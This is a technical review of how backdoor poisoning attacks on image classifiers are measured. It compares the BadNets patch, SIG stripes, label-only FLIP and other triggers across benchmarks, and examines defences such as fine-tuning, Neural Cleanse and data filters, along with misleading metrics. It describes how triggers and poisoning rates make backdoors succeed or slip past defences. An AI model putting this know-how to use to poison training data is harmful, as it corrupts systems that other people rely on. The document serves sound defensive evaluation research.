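Tajalli and colleagues recommend that every evaluation state what the attacker can do, the poisoning rate, the clean accuracy and the ASR. In their benchmark, they also record the dataset, network, target class, random seed and attack settings for each run. An ASR is hard to interpret without a few more details, mainly about the victim images and the clean-model rate. The table gives an example of a full report, with invented results.

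| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Attack | All-to-one, dirty-label; the attacker changes only the training data |
| Dataset and network | CIFAR-10, ResNet18, final epoch of 200 |
| Poison | 500 random images from outside the target class (1% of the training set) |
| Trigger | White 3×3 square, bottom-right corner, identical in training and testing |
| Target class | Airplane |
| Victim images | All 9,000 test images from the other nine classes |
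| Clean accuracy | 94.1%, compared with 94.3% without poison |
| ASR | Mean 90.0%; five runs: 88.4%, 89.1%, 90.2%, 90.8%, 91.5% |
| ASR by class | From 81% (ship) to 96% (frog) |
| Clean-model rate | 0.8%, five networks trained without poison |
| Robust accuracy | 9.1% |
| What changed between runs | Starting parameters, image order and choice of poisoned images |

If a paper has no room for all of this, the most useful supplement is two tables of counts like the one for airplanes, frogs, trucks and dogs, one for the backdoored network and one for the clean network. Readers can use them to calculate the ASR with or without the target class, the rate for each class, the misclassification rate, robust accuracy and the clean-model rate. They need the individual predictions to leave out images that the network already got wrong or to compare two networks image by image. Tajalli and colleagues'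 benchmark stores these predictions along with a list of the poisoned images.

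## How do the two triggers compare, and why do published success rates disagree?

The patch usually needs fewer poisoned images than SIG. But most studies give the patched images a wrong label and the SIG images a correct one, so the gap may come from the labels rather than the patterns. When Zhu and colleagues put each trigger on 432 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, the ASR was 89.2% for the patch and 36.5% for SIG. With correct labels for both, the order may well reverse. Wu, Sun and colleagues got an ASR between 20% and 42% from a black-and-white patch on 500 random airplanes, while published rates for SIG on the same number of images are 48% and 92.5%.

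Those two SIG figures are for nominally the same attack. Other papers report success rates near zero or near 100%, mostly because the experiments differ in ways that a results table rarely shows.

### Tests under one protocol

Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench because papers often tested new attacks and defences too little and under their own settings. The 2022 version tested eight attacks against nine defences and with no defence, using five global poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, four datasets and five networks. This makes 8 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 8,000 evaluations. In the 800 evaluations without a defence, the ASR measures the attack alone.

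In 2024, Wu and colleagues extended the benchmark to 20 attacks and 32 defences, with five poisoning rates, four networks and four datasets. They report 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. Testing every combination of these settings would give 51,200, so the benchmark doesn't cover them all.

All the networks in the 2022 version were trained from scratch with the same basic method, without extras such as data augmentation (random flips and shifts of the training images). This is fair in one sense, but some networks learned poorly. Wu and colleagues report a clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 93.9% for a version of ResNet18 and only 64.7% for EfficientNet-B3. The BadNets patch failed to create a working backdoor in EfficientNet-B3, but this is only weak evidence that the architecture resists backdoors, because a network that learns ten kinds of object poorly may also learn a trigger poorly.

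The same poisoning rate can be harder on SIG than on the patch. At a global rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, a dirty-label attacker can spread 5,000 patches over the nine other classes, while a SIG attacker has to put stripes on every image of the target class. Raising the rate from 5% to 10% increased SIG's ASR on ResNet18 by only about a point and lowered clean accuracy by nine points. The 5% rate is therefore fairer to SIG, and its undefended ASR of 97.1% at that rate is close to the 100% that the patch has reached in other experiments at the same rate.

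### The patch at low poisoning rates

Tajalli and colleagues provide more recent figures for the patch, from ResNet18 models trained on four datasets at two global poisoning rates. They didn't test SIG, but they tested the Blended trigger, which also covers the whole image with a fixed pattern. Both attacks in the table change the labels of the poisoned images.

| Dataset | Patch, 5% poisoned | Patch, 0.3% poisoned | Blended, 5% poisoned | Blended, 0.3% poisoned |
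|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 88.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.97% | 94.0% | 99.4% | 84.2% |
| Imagenette | 100% | 86.7% | 98.9% | 73.5% |

At 5%, the patch and Blended are almost tied because neither has much room to improve. At 0.3%, the patch is ahead by 5 to 13 points on every dataset, even though it changes the images less by most measures. Both attacks use wrong labels, so this comparison is better evidence that a small, intense pattern is easier to learn than a faint one spread over the image. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of SIG, because SIG's stripes are far more regular than the Hello Kitty picture Blended uses.

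The fall in attack success from 100% on CIFAR-10 to 86.7% on Imagenette may reflect both larger photographs and fewer poisoned images. A poisoning rate of 0.3% is 150 images on CIFAR-10 and 300 on Tiny ImageNet, but fewer than 30 on Imagenette, which has only about 9,500 training images in its standard version. The Imagenette result is arguably more impressive because it required so few poisoned images.

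The patch also worked on every network that Tajalli and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. The ResNet18 results in this comparison are the same as the 5% results above.

| Attack | ResNet18 | VGG16 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| BppAttack (fewer colours) | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% |

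ViT-Small, a vision transformer, had a clean accuracy of only about 81%, compared with about 94% for the other two networks. The subtler triggers mostly failed on it, while the patch and Blended did not. The patch scored 100% on all three networks, so it is reliable at this rate, but we can't tell which network learns it most easily. A test at 0.3% or less might reveal a difference.

Tajalli and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking of attacks, because the attacks assume different kinds of access. An attacker who controls the whole training process should do better than one who can only edit training images.

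### SIG at 0.36% and at 92.5%

*Checkerboard* reports two very different success rates for SIG on CIFAR-10. In its main comparison, where every attack gets 20 poisoned images and can change any pixel by at most 10 brightness levels, SIG's ASR is 0.36%. In a separate comparison, where every attack gets 500 poisoned images and uses its own published settings, SIG's ASR is 92.5%.

The table shows both results for several clean-label attacks. COMBAT trains a separate network to generate its triggers.

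| Attack | 20 images, peak change 10 | 500 images, published settings |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | 0.36% | 92.5% |
| Narcissus | 0.53% | 50.1% |
| Turner and colleagues' attack | 0.57% | 23.1% |
| COMBAT | 6.08% | 92.2% |
| Yu and colleagues' attack | 10.2% | 93.1% |
| Chessboard | 95.7% | 100% (peak change 16) |

SIG is last in the first column and close to the best of the older attacks in the second. Its 0.36% is below the clean-model rate of 5.2%, but that rate is for the chessboard, not the stripes. The safe conclusion is that 20 faintly striped airplanes did not create a backdoor. Making the stripes 1.5 times as strong at test time raised the ASR only to 0.37%, so there was no weak backdoor that a stronger trigger could activate.

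Both figures are correct. The first comes from a fixed-budget comparison, in which every attack has the same number of images and the same limit on pixel changes, so an attack can't win just by being more conspicuous. This is the right design for finding out which pattern a network learns most readily. Defenders worried about very small amounts of poison also need results like these.

The result of a fixed-budget comparison depends on the budget chosen. Twenty images and a peak of 10 suit the chessboard but almost no other trigger in the table. The SIG paper put stripes twice as strong on a fifth of the target class, which would be 1,000 images on CIFAR-10. The main comparison therefore tests SIG at half that strength and with a fiftieth of the images, so it doesn't show that SIG is ineffective.

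Published settings avoid that problem because each attack runs roughly as its designers intended. They are better for checking whether an attack works at all, or for producing a backdoored network to test a defence on. But the attacks then differ in how much they alter the images, so a high rank may reflect a stronger trigger rather than a better one. The SIG row doesn't give the strength of the stripes. It isn't possible to say how much of the 92-point difference comes from having 25 times as many images and how much from the stripes.

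Published settings for SIG also vary. With 500 poisoned images, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports a success rate of 48.2%, while *Checkerboard* reports 92.5%. Stripe strength, which varies between papers, seems the most likely main cause of this difference, but only a test that varied it alone could confirm that.

A single success rate summarizes either comparison poorly. Plotting ASR against the number of poisoned images, for two or three trigger strengths, would include both the 0.36% and the 92.5% results and show how ASR changes between them.

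### How many images, and a share of what?

A small difference in the number of poisoned images can change the ASR greatly if the attack is near the point where it starts to work. In *Checkerboard*, using 13% more poisoned images (520 instead of 460) on a 100-class ImageNet subset raised the chessboard's ASR from 59.2% to 83.8%. The BadNets patch's ASR rose from 1.7% to 62.6% when Zhu and colleagues doubled the number of images from 54 to 108. Two papers that both describe their poisoning rate as "about 0.2%" could easily report very different ASRs for this reason.

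Poisoning more images doesn't always raise the ASR. Tajalli and colleagues tested Adap-Patch, an attack designed to stop poisoned images from forming their own cluster inside the network. On CIFAR-10, its ASR fell from 92.2% with 0.3% of the images poisoned to 30.1% with 5% poisoned. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 3.0% at the lower poisoning rate to 66.7% at the higher one.

A fixed percentage also doesn't make datasets of different sizes comparable. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, so the number of poisoned images grew with it. The success of the four attacks they tested changed considerably, without a consistent trend. They concluded that the percentage alone is not a valid measure of the attacker's budget. Papers could easily report the number of poisoned images as well, which would remove some of the confusion.

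A reported poisoning rate can also be a percentage of either the whole training set or the target class. The 520 poisoned images in the ImageNet subset are 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the target class. *Checkerboard* gives the 0.4% in its abstract and both rates in the paper. Its 20 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 are 0.4% of the target class. A reader who saw "0.4%" beside both results might think that the two attacks poisoned the same share of the data, but the poisoned share of the target class differs by a factor of 100.

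The global rate is more useful for estimating how likely an inspector is to come across a poisoned image in a random sample of the whole set. For a clean-label attack, the class rate is more useful because it shows what share of the available images the attacker has used and how close the attack is to spoiling the class.

### Stronger triggers at test time

Some papers test with the same trigger strength as in training, and others test with a stronger one. *Checkerboard* reports both results for most of its attacks, using the same trained networks, so the difference comes from the trigger strength. With a trigger 1.5 times as strong as in training, COMBAT's ASR rose from 6.1% to 23.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.7% to 85.4% on the ImageNet subset. A table that compared COMBAT's results with the stronger trigger to other attacks' results at training strength would be badly misleading.

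A stronger trigger at test time can partly make up for a faint one in training. When the chessboard trigger had a strength of 12 in the ImageNet training images, its attack success rate was 50.3% at the same strength in testing and 89.2% at double that strength.

Test strength may also explain a disagreement about Narcissus. Tajalli and colleagues report a 98.9% success rate on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, while *Checkerboard* reports 50.1% with 500. Tajalli and colleagues tested with a trigger whose largest pixel change was three times that of the training trigger. The *Checkerboard* table doesn't list a test strength for Narcissus. Other differences in training could contribute, but the number of poisoned images probably doesn't explain the gap, because using more of them should raise the success rate.

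### Which class is the target?

A strong attack works on nearly any target class, but a weak one may not, as with the SIG ramp on MNIST. For the chessboard with 20 images, *Checkerboard* reports an ASR of 90.4% to 96.8% across all ten CIFAR-10 target classes. Across ten target classes in the ImageNet subset, the ASR ranged from 79.3% to 87.6%.

Most papers report results only for target class 0, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10. For the chessboard, this class gave an ASR of 95.7%, slightly above the ten-class average of 93.0%. On CIFAR-100, its ASR was slightly below average. These differences are small, but many papers claim to beat a rival by two or three points, and a different target class could reverse such a result.

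In a source-specific attack, the success rate also depends on the source class. Dey and Islam used sinusoidal stripes for four pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and measured success rates of 99.7% for truck to deer, 99.4% for car to truck, 94.7% for dog to cat and 94.4% for cat to dog. Ordinary confusion between classes doesn't explain this order, since a clean network misclassifies dogs as cats much more often than trucks as deer.

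Schwarzschild and colleagues found that the choice of classes had a much larger effect on attacks that need no trigger and aim at a single chosen image. The original papers had mostly tested one pair of classes, such as frog and airplane, and success rates changed greatly when the pairs were random. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend random pairs for backdoor attacks too. This seems right for measuring how well an attack works in general, although a fixed pair makes a published result easier to reproduce.

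### Network, training and resolution

In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues reran earlier attacks under conditions close to those of the original papers, then changed one condition at a time. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded in 69% of trials on the original type of network, a variant of AlexNet, but in 18% on a ResNet-18. Data augmentation reduced the success of every attack they tested.

They then ran all the attacks under one standard protocol. Turner and colleagues' attack had succeeded in 86% of trials under conditions like those of its own paper, but it succeeded in only 1% under the standard protocol with training from scratch on CIFAR-10. Both tests used 500 poisoned images, and the standard protocol used a larger patch. But it let the attacker alter other pixels only half as much, and the victims were three common networks instead of one narrow ResNet. Because several conditions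 changed together, the experiment doesn't show which of them lowered the success rate. It does show that an ASR of 86% can depend as much on the experimental conditions as on the attack.

Comparisons between networks can also depend on the strength of the test trigger. With the chessboard on 20 CIFAR-10 images, *Checkerboard* reports a gap of 63 points between DenseNet-121 and a small vision transformer. The gap was 20 points with a test trigger twice as strong, so the transformer had learned much more of the backdoor than the first comparison suggested.

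Transformers don't seem to be resistant in general. When networks pretrained on the full ImageNet were fine-tuned on the poisoned subset, the ASR was 79.2% for Swin-T, a transformer, and 82.1% for the convolutional ResNet-50. This supports the suggestion that the transformers trained from scratch did badly because CIFAR-10 is too small for them. The support is indirect, because the dataset, the trigger strength and the number of poisoned images all differed between the two experiments.

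Resolution probably matters more for SIG than for the patch. On the ImageNet subset, whose images are 224 pixels wide, SIG's ASR was 0.11% with stripes of strength 16 on 40% of the target class. Too little poison is unlikely to be the reason, since the original SIG attack poisoned only 20% of the class.

The width of the stripes is a more likely cause. If the experimenters kept the usual six waves per image, each wave was about 37 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, instead of about five in a 32-pixel one. The squared difference between neighbouring pixels then falls from 0.62 to 0.014, a factor of 44, so the stripes would look much more like ordinary shading. A similar pattern at the higher resolution would need seven times as many waves, or f = 42.

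The patch has a simpler version of the same problem. A 3×3 square covers a much smaller share of a larger image, so experimenters usually enlarge the patch. Tajalli and colleagues measured a total pixel change from the patch that was more than four times as large on Tiny ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, which suggests that they enlarged it too. Results labelled "BadNets" can therefore come from patches of different sizes, and patch size has a large effect on the ASR.

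### A reproduction that worked for the stripes and failed for the patch

The best-documented disagreement concerns an attack that changes only labels. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) considers an attacker who labels images for someone else and can't alter them. No training image contains the trigger, which appears only at test time.

The attack, called FLIP, starts by training networks on an ordinary poisoned dataset, with triggered trucks labelled "deer", and recording how their parameters change. It then searches for labels for the clean images that would push a network's parameters in nearly the same direction. Finally, it changes the labels for which the search most strongly favours a wrong class. The victim trains on unaltered images with some wrong labels, and the resulting network responds to the trigger even though none of those images contained it.

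Jha and colleagues tested three triggers on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32: faint sinusoidal stripes that change pixel values by at most 6, a 3×3 black-and-white patch in each of the four corners, and a change to just three pixels. They averaged each ASR over ten runs and measured it only on truck images with the trigger.

| Labels changed | Stripes | Patches in four corners | Three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
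| 150 (0.3%) | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 (1%) | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

This comparison of patches and stripes is fairer than most because both triggers are tested with the same kind of labels and network and the same number of changed labels. The patches do much better at 300 changed labels, and the two are level from 1,000 onwards. But the stripes are less than a third as strong as in the original SIG attack, and the test uses four patches, which is more than BadNets normally uses.

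The stripes did worse on other networks. With 1,500 changed labels, Jha and colleagues report an ASR of 82.4% for a ResNet-18 and 69.5% for VGG-19. When they trained a ResNet-18 on labels computed for a ResNet-32, the ASR was 98%, so the 82.4% seems to reflect a less successful search for labels on ResNet-18 rather than greater resistance to the attack.

In 2026, Dey and Islam tried to reproduce the ResNet-32 results as the starting point for a study of defences. They changed 1,500 labels and used the same pair of classes.

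| Setting | Clean accuracy, published | Clean accuracy, reproduced | ASR, published | ASR, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels changed | 92.4% | 92.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Stripes | 89.9% | 89.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Patch | 89.9% | 89.9% | 99.9% | 32.4% |

The result for the stripes reproduced almost perfectly. The patch's attack success rate fell more than 67 points short of the published figure, even though its clean accuracy matched to within a tenth of a point. Dey and Islam infer that their training procedure was not at fault, which is reasonable, since an error there would probably have affected clean accuracy or the stripes as well. They trained only one network with the patch and three with the stripes, but chance is unlikely to explain the patch's 32.4% success rate, because ten published runs average 99.9%.

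Dey and Islam attribute the discrepancy to a difference in triggers. They put a patch in one corner, which changes 9 pixels, while the published result is for patches in all four corners, which change 36. Both papers name the pattern after Turner, so comparing the two tables by name alone would suggest that the attack can't be reproduced.

This explanation is plausible, and the three-pixel trigger supports it. With the same number of changed labels, that trigger had an ASR of 29.9%, close to the 32.4% for the single patch, so label-only poisoning may work badly with small triggers. The labels may instead have been computed for four patches, in which case the test images contained only a quarter of the pattern that the model was meant to learn. The paper doesn't make clear which labels the patch experiment used.

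Dey and Islam did not report a run with the four-corner version, which would show whether the missing patches explain the whole gap. They describe the patch result as partial, draw no conclusions about defences from it, and base all their claims on the stripe results.

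## What does a success rate measured after a defence show?

Researchers often use the patch and the stripes to test defences. They train a network on poisoned images, measure its ASR and clean accuracy, apply the defence and measure both again. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* compares 11 defences in this way, with BadNets and SIG among its ten attacks. The defences discussed here are of three kinds:

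- A data filter looks for poisoned images in the training set and deletes them, and the owner then trains a new network.
- A repair changes the parameters of a network that already has a backdoor, usually with the help of a small set of clean images.
- An input screen leaves the network alone and rejects suspicious images when it is in use.

The same ASR means something different for each kind of defence. If an input screen rejects 95% of triggered images, the ASR is at most 5%, but the backdoor may still work on every image that gets through. With a data filter, the ASR depends on how many poisoned images the filter misses. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the patch barely worked with 54 poisoned images but usually worked with 108. Judged by ASR, a filter that missed 54 out of 500 would therefore look excellent, while one that missed 108 would look poor.

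### Repairing the patch and the stripes

Wu and colleagues report that most defences in BackdoorBench remove the BadNets backdoor easily. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, reran several of them under the benchmark's settings, with the patch on 10% of CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning, which trains the backdoored network further on clean images, left an ASR of 1.5%, and the ASR was below 5% in all 11 runs.

SIG can survive repairs of this sort. *BaDExpert* (2023) reports the following results for SIG on CIFAR-10, in a set-up separate from BackdoorBench.

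| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 93.8% |
| Fine-pruning | 58.3% | 82.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 86.5% | 93.5% |

Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the network. Here it lowered the ASR by 24 percentage points and clean accuracy by 12. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small trigger, didn't weaken the attack. Some other defences did much better, and the ASR after defence ranged from 1.6% to 86.5% across the nine in the comparison.

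The experiments behind the 1.5% and 58.3% figures differ in more than the trigger, so the gap between them doesn't show how much harder the stripes are to remove. The set-up can evidently affect the result as much as the trigger does. When Xu and colleagues applied the benchmark's fine-tuning settings in their own set-up, with a similar network and the BadNets patch on 5% of the images, the ASR after fine-tuning was 37%, and it fell below 5% in only one of eight runs.

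The poisoning rate may explain part of that difference. Wu and colleagues found that the ASR remaining after fine-tuning often rises with the poisoning rate and then falls sharply. When they examined Turner and colleagues' attack, the network backdoored with 5% of the training set poisoned already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, compared with 92% at a poisoning rate of 10%. A network that makes few errors has little loss left to reduce, so fine-tuning hardly changes it. At 10%, fine-tuning has more errors to correct, so it changes the network more and disrupts the backdoor.

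Something similar happened in pruned SIG networks. Adversarial neuron pruning removes the neurons most sensitive to small changes in their weights. It removed 328 neurons when 5% of the training set carried stripes and 466 when 10% did. After pruning, the striped images still formed a cluster inside the 5% network but not inside the 10% network. The 5% result is the more useful test, because at 10%, where the defence looks better, every image of the target class carries stripes.

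The trigger's settings also affect how well a defence works. In the 2022 version of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that narrower SIG stripes were harder to defend against and that larger BadNets patches were easier for defences to find.

### Why a search for a small trigger can miss the stripes

For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign an image to that class. A network without a backdoor should need a fairly large change for every class. If one class needs an unusually small change, the method treats that change as a trigger and uses it to repair the network.

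The BadNets patch fits this assumption because it covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, while the SIG stripes alter seven-eighths of it. Even if the search recovered the stripes exactly, they might look no smaller than the changes required for a class without a backdoor, and the method would not detect the attack. A high ASR wouldn't make detection easier, because the method looks for a small trigger rather than a strong backdoor.

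Neural Cleanse may still detect a trigger spread over the whole image, because its search may find a small pattern that happens to activate the same backdoor. When Wu and colleagues repeated their evaluations with five random seeds, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in some runs and missed it in others. The ASR fell sharply when it detected the backdoor and otherwise stayed high, so the average ASR could be far from the result of any single run.

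### What 183 defence papers tested

In November 2025, Abad and colleagues published *The Last Line of Defense*, a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. It covers 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences on AI and security. BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks in these papers, and SIG was among the top five. The review lists SIG as the newest of the five, with a date of 2021, although Barni and colleagues published it in 2019.

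More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The review states in its conclusion that these papers used only those datasets, which is a much stronger claim and is hard to reconcile with its finding that most defences were tested on three datasets. About 20% of the papers used the full ImageNet.

Abad and colleagues found several gaps:

- Few papers tested clean-label attacks, so SIG is an exception among the common test cases.
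- Only about 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence.
- About 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.
- Most didn't discuss what the defence does to a network without a backdoor.
- Many didn't report the ASR before the defence.

Papers often omitted clean accuracy too. About 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported ASR, but only 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy. This omission is serious because a defence can lower the ASR simply by ruining the network.

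Abad and colleagues give an example from their own experiments, which tested defences with their default settings on three datasets, using five attacks that included BadNets but not SIG. The table shows some of their CIFAR-100 results, averaged over several attacks and networks.

| Defence | ASR, 0.5% poisoned | ASR, 20% poisoned | Clean accuracy, 0.5% poisoned | Clean accuracy, no poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
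| AIBD | 0.0% | 23.1% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Neural attention distillation | 32.0% | 25.0% | 65.1% | 68.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 41.4% | 95.3% | 53.6% | 69.1% |

With 0.5% of the images poisoned, AIBD reduces the attack success rate to zero, but the resulting network classifies almost no images correctly. Neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes the network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself, leaves about a third of the attack intact and the network usable. Spectral signatures, a data filter, lets more of the attack through as more images are poisoned.

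Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings may have put some of these defences at a disadvantage. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tune a defence against it. Across ten runs with the BadNets patch on 0.5% of CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied a lot for more than half of the defences.

### Combining the two measures

BackdoorBench combines the changes in ASR and clean accuracy into one score, the defence effectiveness rating:

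DER = [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that reduces the ASR from 100% to 0% without lowering accuracy scores 1. A defence that removes the backdoor completely but also reduces clean accuracy from 94% to 10% scores (1 − 0.84 + 1)/2 = 0.58, which is better than doing nothing, even though the network is useless.

The score also depends on the attack's initial strength. If SIG starts at an ASR of 48%, a perfect defence scores only 0.74. A defence that reduces the patch's ASR from 100% to 30% scores 0.85, even though the backdoor still works. Comparing DER across the two triggers could make the worse result look better. Reporting ASR and clean accuracy separately, before and after the defence, avoids both problems.

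A defence can itself lower clean accuracy, even when there is no backdoor to remove. Xu and colleagues applied the same defences to control networks trained in the same way with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a BadNets backdoor. Fine-tuning lowered the BadNets network's accuracy by 2.1 points and the control's by only 0.13. But I-BAU, which trains a network to resist adversarial changes, lowered the control's accuracy by 5.7 points, more than it lowered the backdoored network's.

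The training schedule can determine whether a defence appears to raise or lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues changed only the schedule of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, so that the rate never fell during training. On the BadNets controls, three repairs based on fine-tuning had lowered accuracy by an average of 0.5 points under the normal schedule. Under the altered schedule they raised it by 2.1 points, because the networks' training was unfinished and the repairs completed it. Someone who reported only the second result could claim that the defence improves the network.

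### Better detection, worse protection

Many papers measure how well a data filter finds poisoned examples but don't train a new network on the remaining data. Dey and Islam did both in October 2026, using the label-only attack with sinusoidal stripes and 1,500 changed labels.

Dey and Islam compared two ways of ranking the training images by how suspicious they looked. Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors, compares each label with the probabilities that a classifier predicts. A prototype check compares each image's features with the average features of every class. Both used features from DINOv2, a public network trained without labels. For the dog-to-cat attack, they deleted the 2,728 most suspicious images in each ranking and trained a new network.

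| Filter, dog to cat | AUROC | ASR after retraining | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3% | 90.6% |
| Prototype check | 0.951 | 25.7% | 92.0% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Confident Learning had a slightly higher AUROC, but the attack success rate after its use was 2.6 times as high. Subtracting the clean-model rate of 6.1% from both success rates raises the ratio to 3.1.

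AUROC covers the whole ranking, whereas the filter deletes only the top of it. An invented example with the same numbers of images shows how the two can disagree:

1. Filter A ranks all 1,500 poisoned images just below 1,940 clean ones. Its AUROC is 1 − 1,940/48,500 = 0.96. Deleting the top 2,728 images removes 788 poisoned ones and leaves 712.
2. Filter B ranks 1,350 poisoned images at the very top and the other 150 in the middle of the clean images. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Deleting the top 2,728 leaves only those 150.

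A score that gives more weight to the top of the ranking would help. One such score, the area under the precision-recall curve, was 0.727 for the prototype check and 0.353 for Confident Learning, which ranks them correctly. But a third filter, which checks whether an image's nearest neighbours have the same label, scored 0.348 and left an ASR of 53.6%. Confident Learning had almost the same score but left an ASR of 67.3%. Perhaps these two filters missed different poisoned images, since some contribute much more to a backdoor than others. Measuring a filter's effect on the ASR therefore requires training the network again.

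The source of the features mattered more than the choice of ranking method. The neighbour check had an AUROC of 0.967 with DINOv2 features, but only 0.546, barely better than guessing, with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels. That network had learned to fit the labels the filter was checking. DINOv2 features may not help every filter. Activation clustering, which ignores the labels and looks for a separate group of images within a class, did much worse with them.

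### What a low rate leaves open

A low attack success rate after a defence applies only to the trigger that was tested. Experimenters test the trigger they planted, but an owner who suspects a backdoor doesn't know which trigger to test. Barni and colleagues put two triggers in one network, and a test with only one of them could miss the other.

A success rate measured after a defence also applies only to the trigger strength tested. Without a defence, strengthening the SIG stripes at test time tripled the success rate for one traffic sign. A repaired network that does not respond to stripes of strength 20 might still respond to stripes of strength 60, so a test of a defence against SIG should include several strengths.

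The ASR measured after a defence can depend heavily on which classes the attack uses, so testing a single pair can make a defence look more effective than it is. Dey and Islam tested SPECTRE, a data filter that looks for statistical outliers in each class, on two source-specific attacks. It deleted 20% of every class both times. The ASR of the truck-to-deer attack fell from 99.7% to 1.0%, but that of the dog-to-cat attack fell only from 94.7% to 51.3%.

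Even a successful defence may not bring the ASR to zero. Xu and colleagues accepted a control network only if its ASR was below 5%, and the SIG controls failed this test. Ten striped images are unlikely to create a backdoor, so the controls' successes were probably ordinary errors caused by the strong stripes. An ASR of 6% for SIG after a defence might therefore mean that the defence worked completely, and comparing it with a clean model's ASR would help to show whether it did. Robust accuracy would show whether the network now recognises the triggered images or just gives them a different wrong label.

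A low attack success rate (ASR) after a defence doesn't prove that the backdoor has gone. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) found that networks with a low measured ASR can still be biased towards the target class. Tajalli and colleagues point out that an attack that gets past one defence may still leave traces that another method could find, so a high ASR after one defence shows only that this defence failed.
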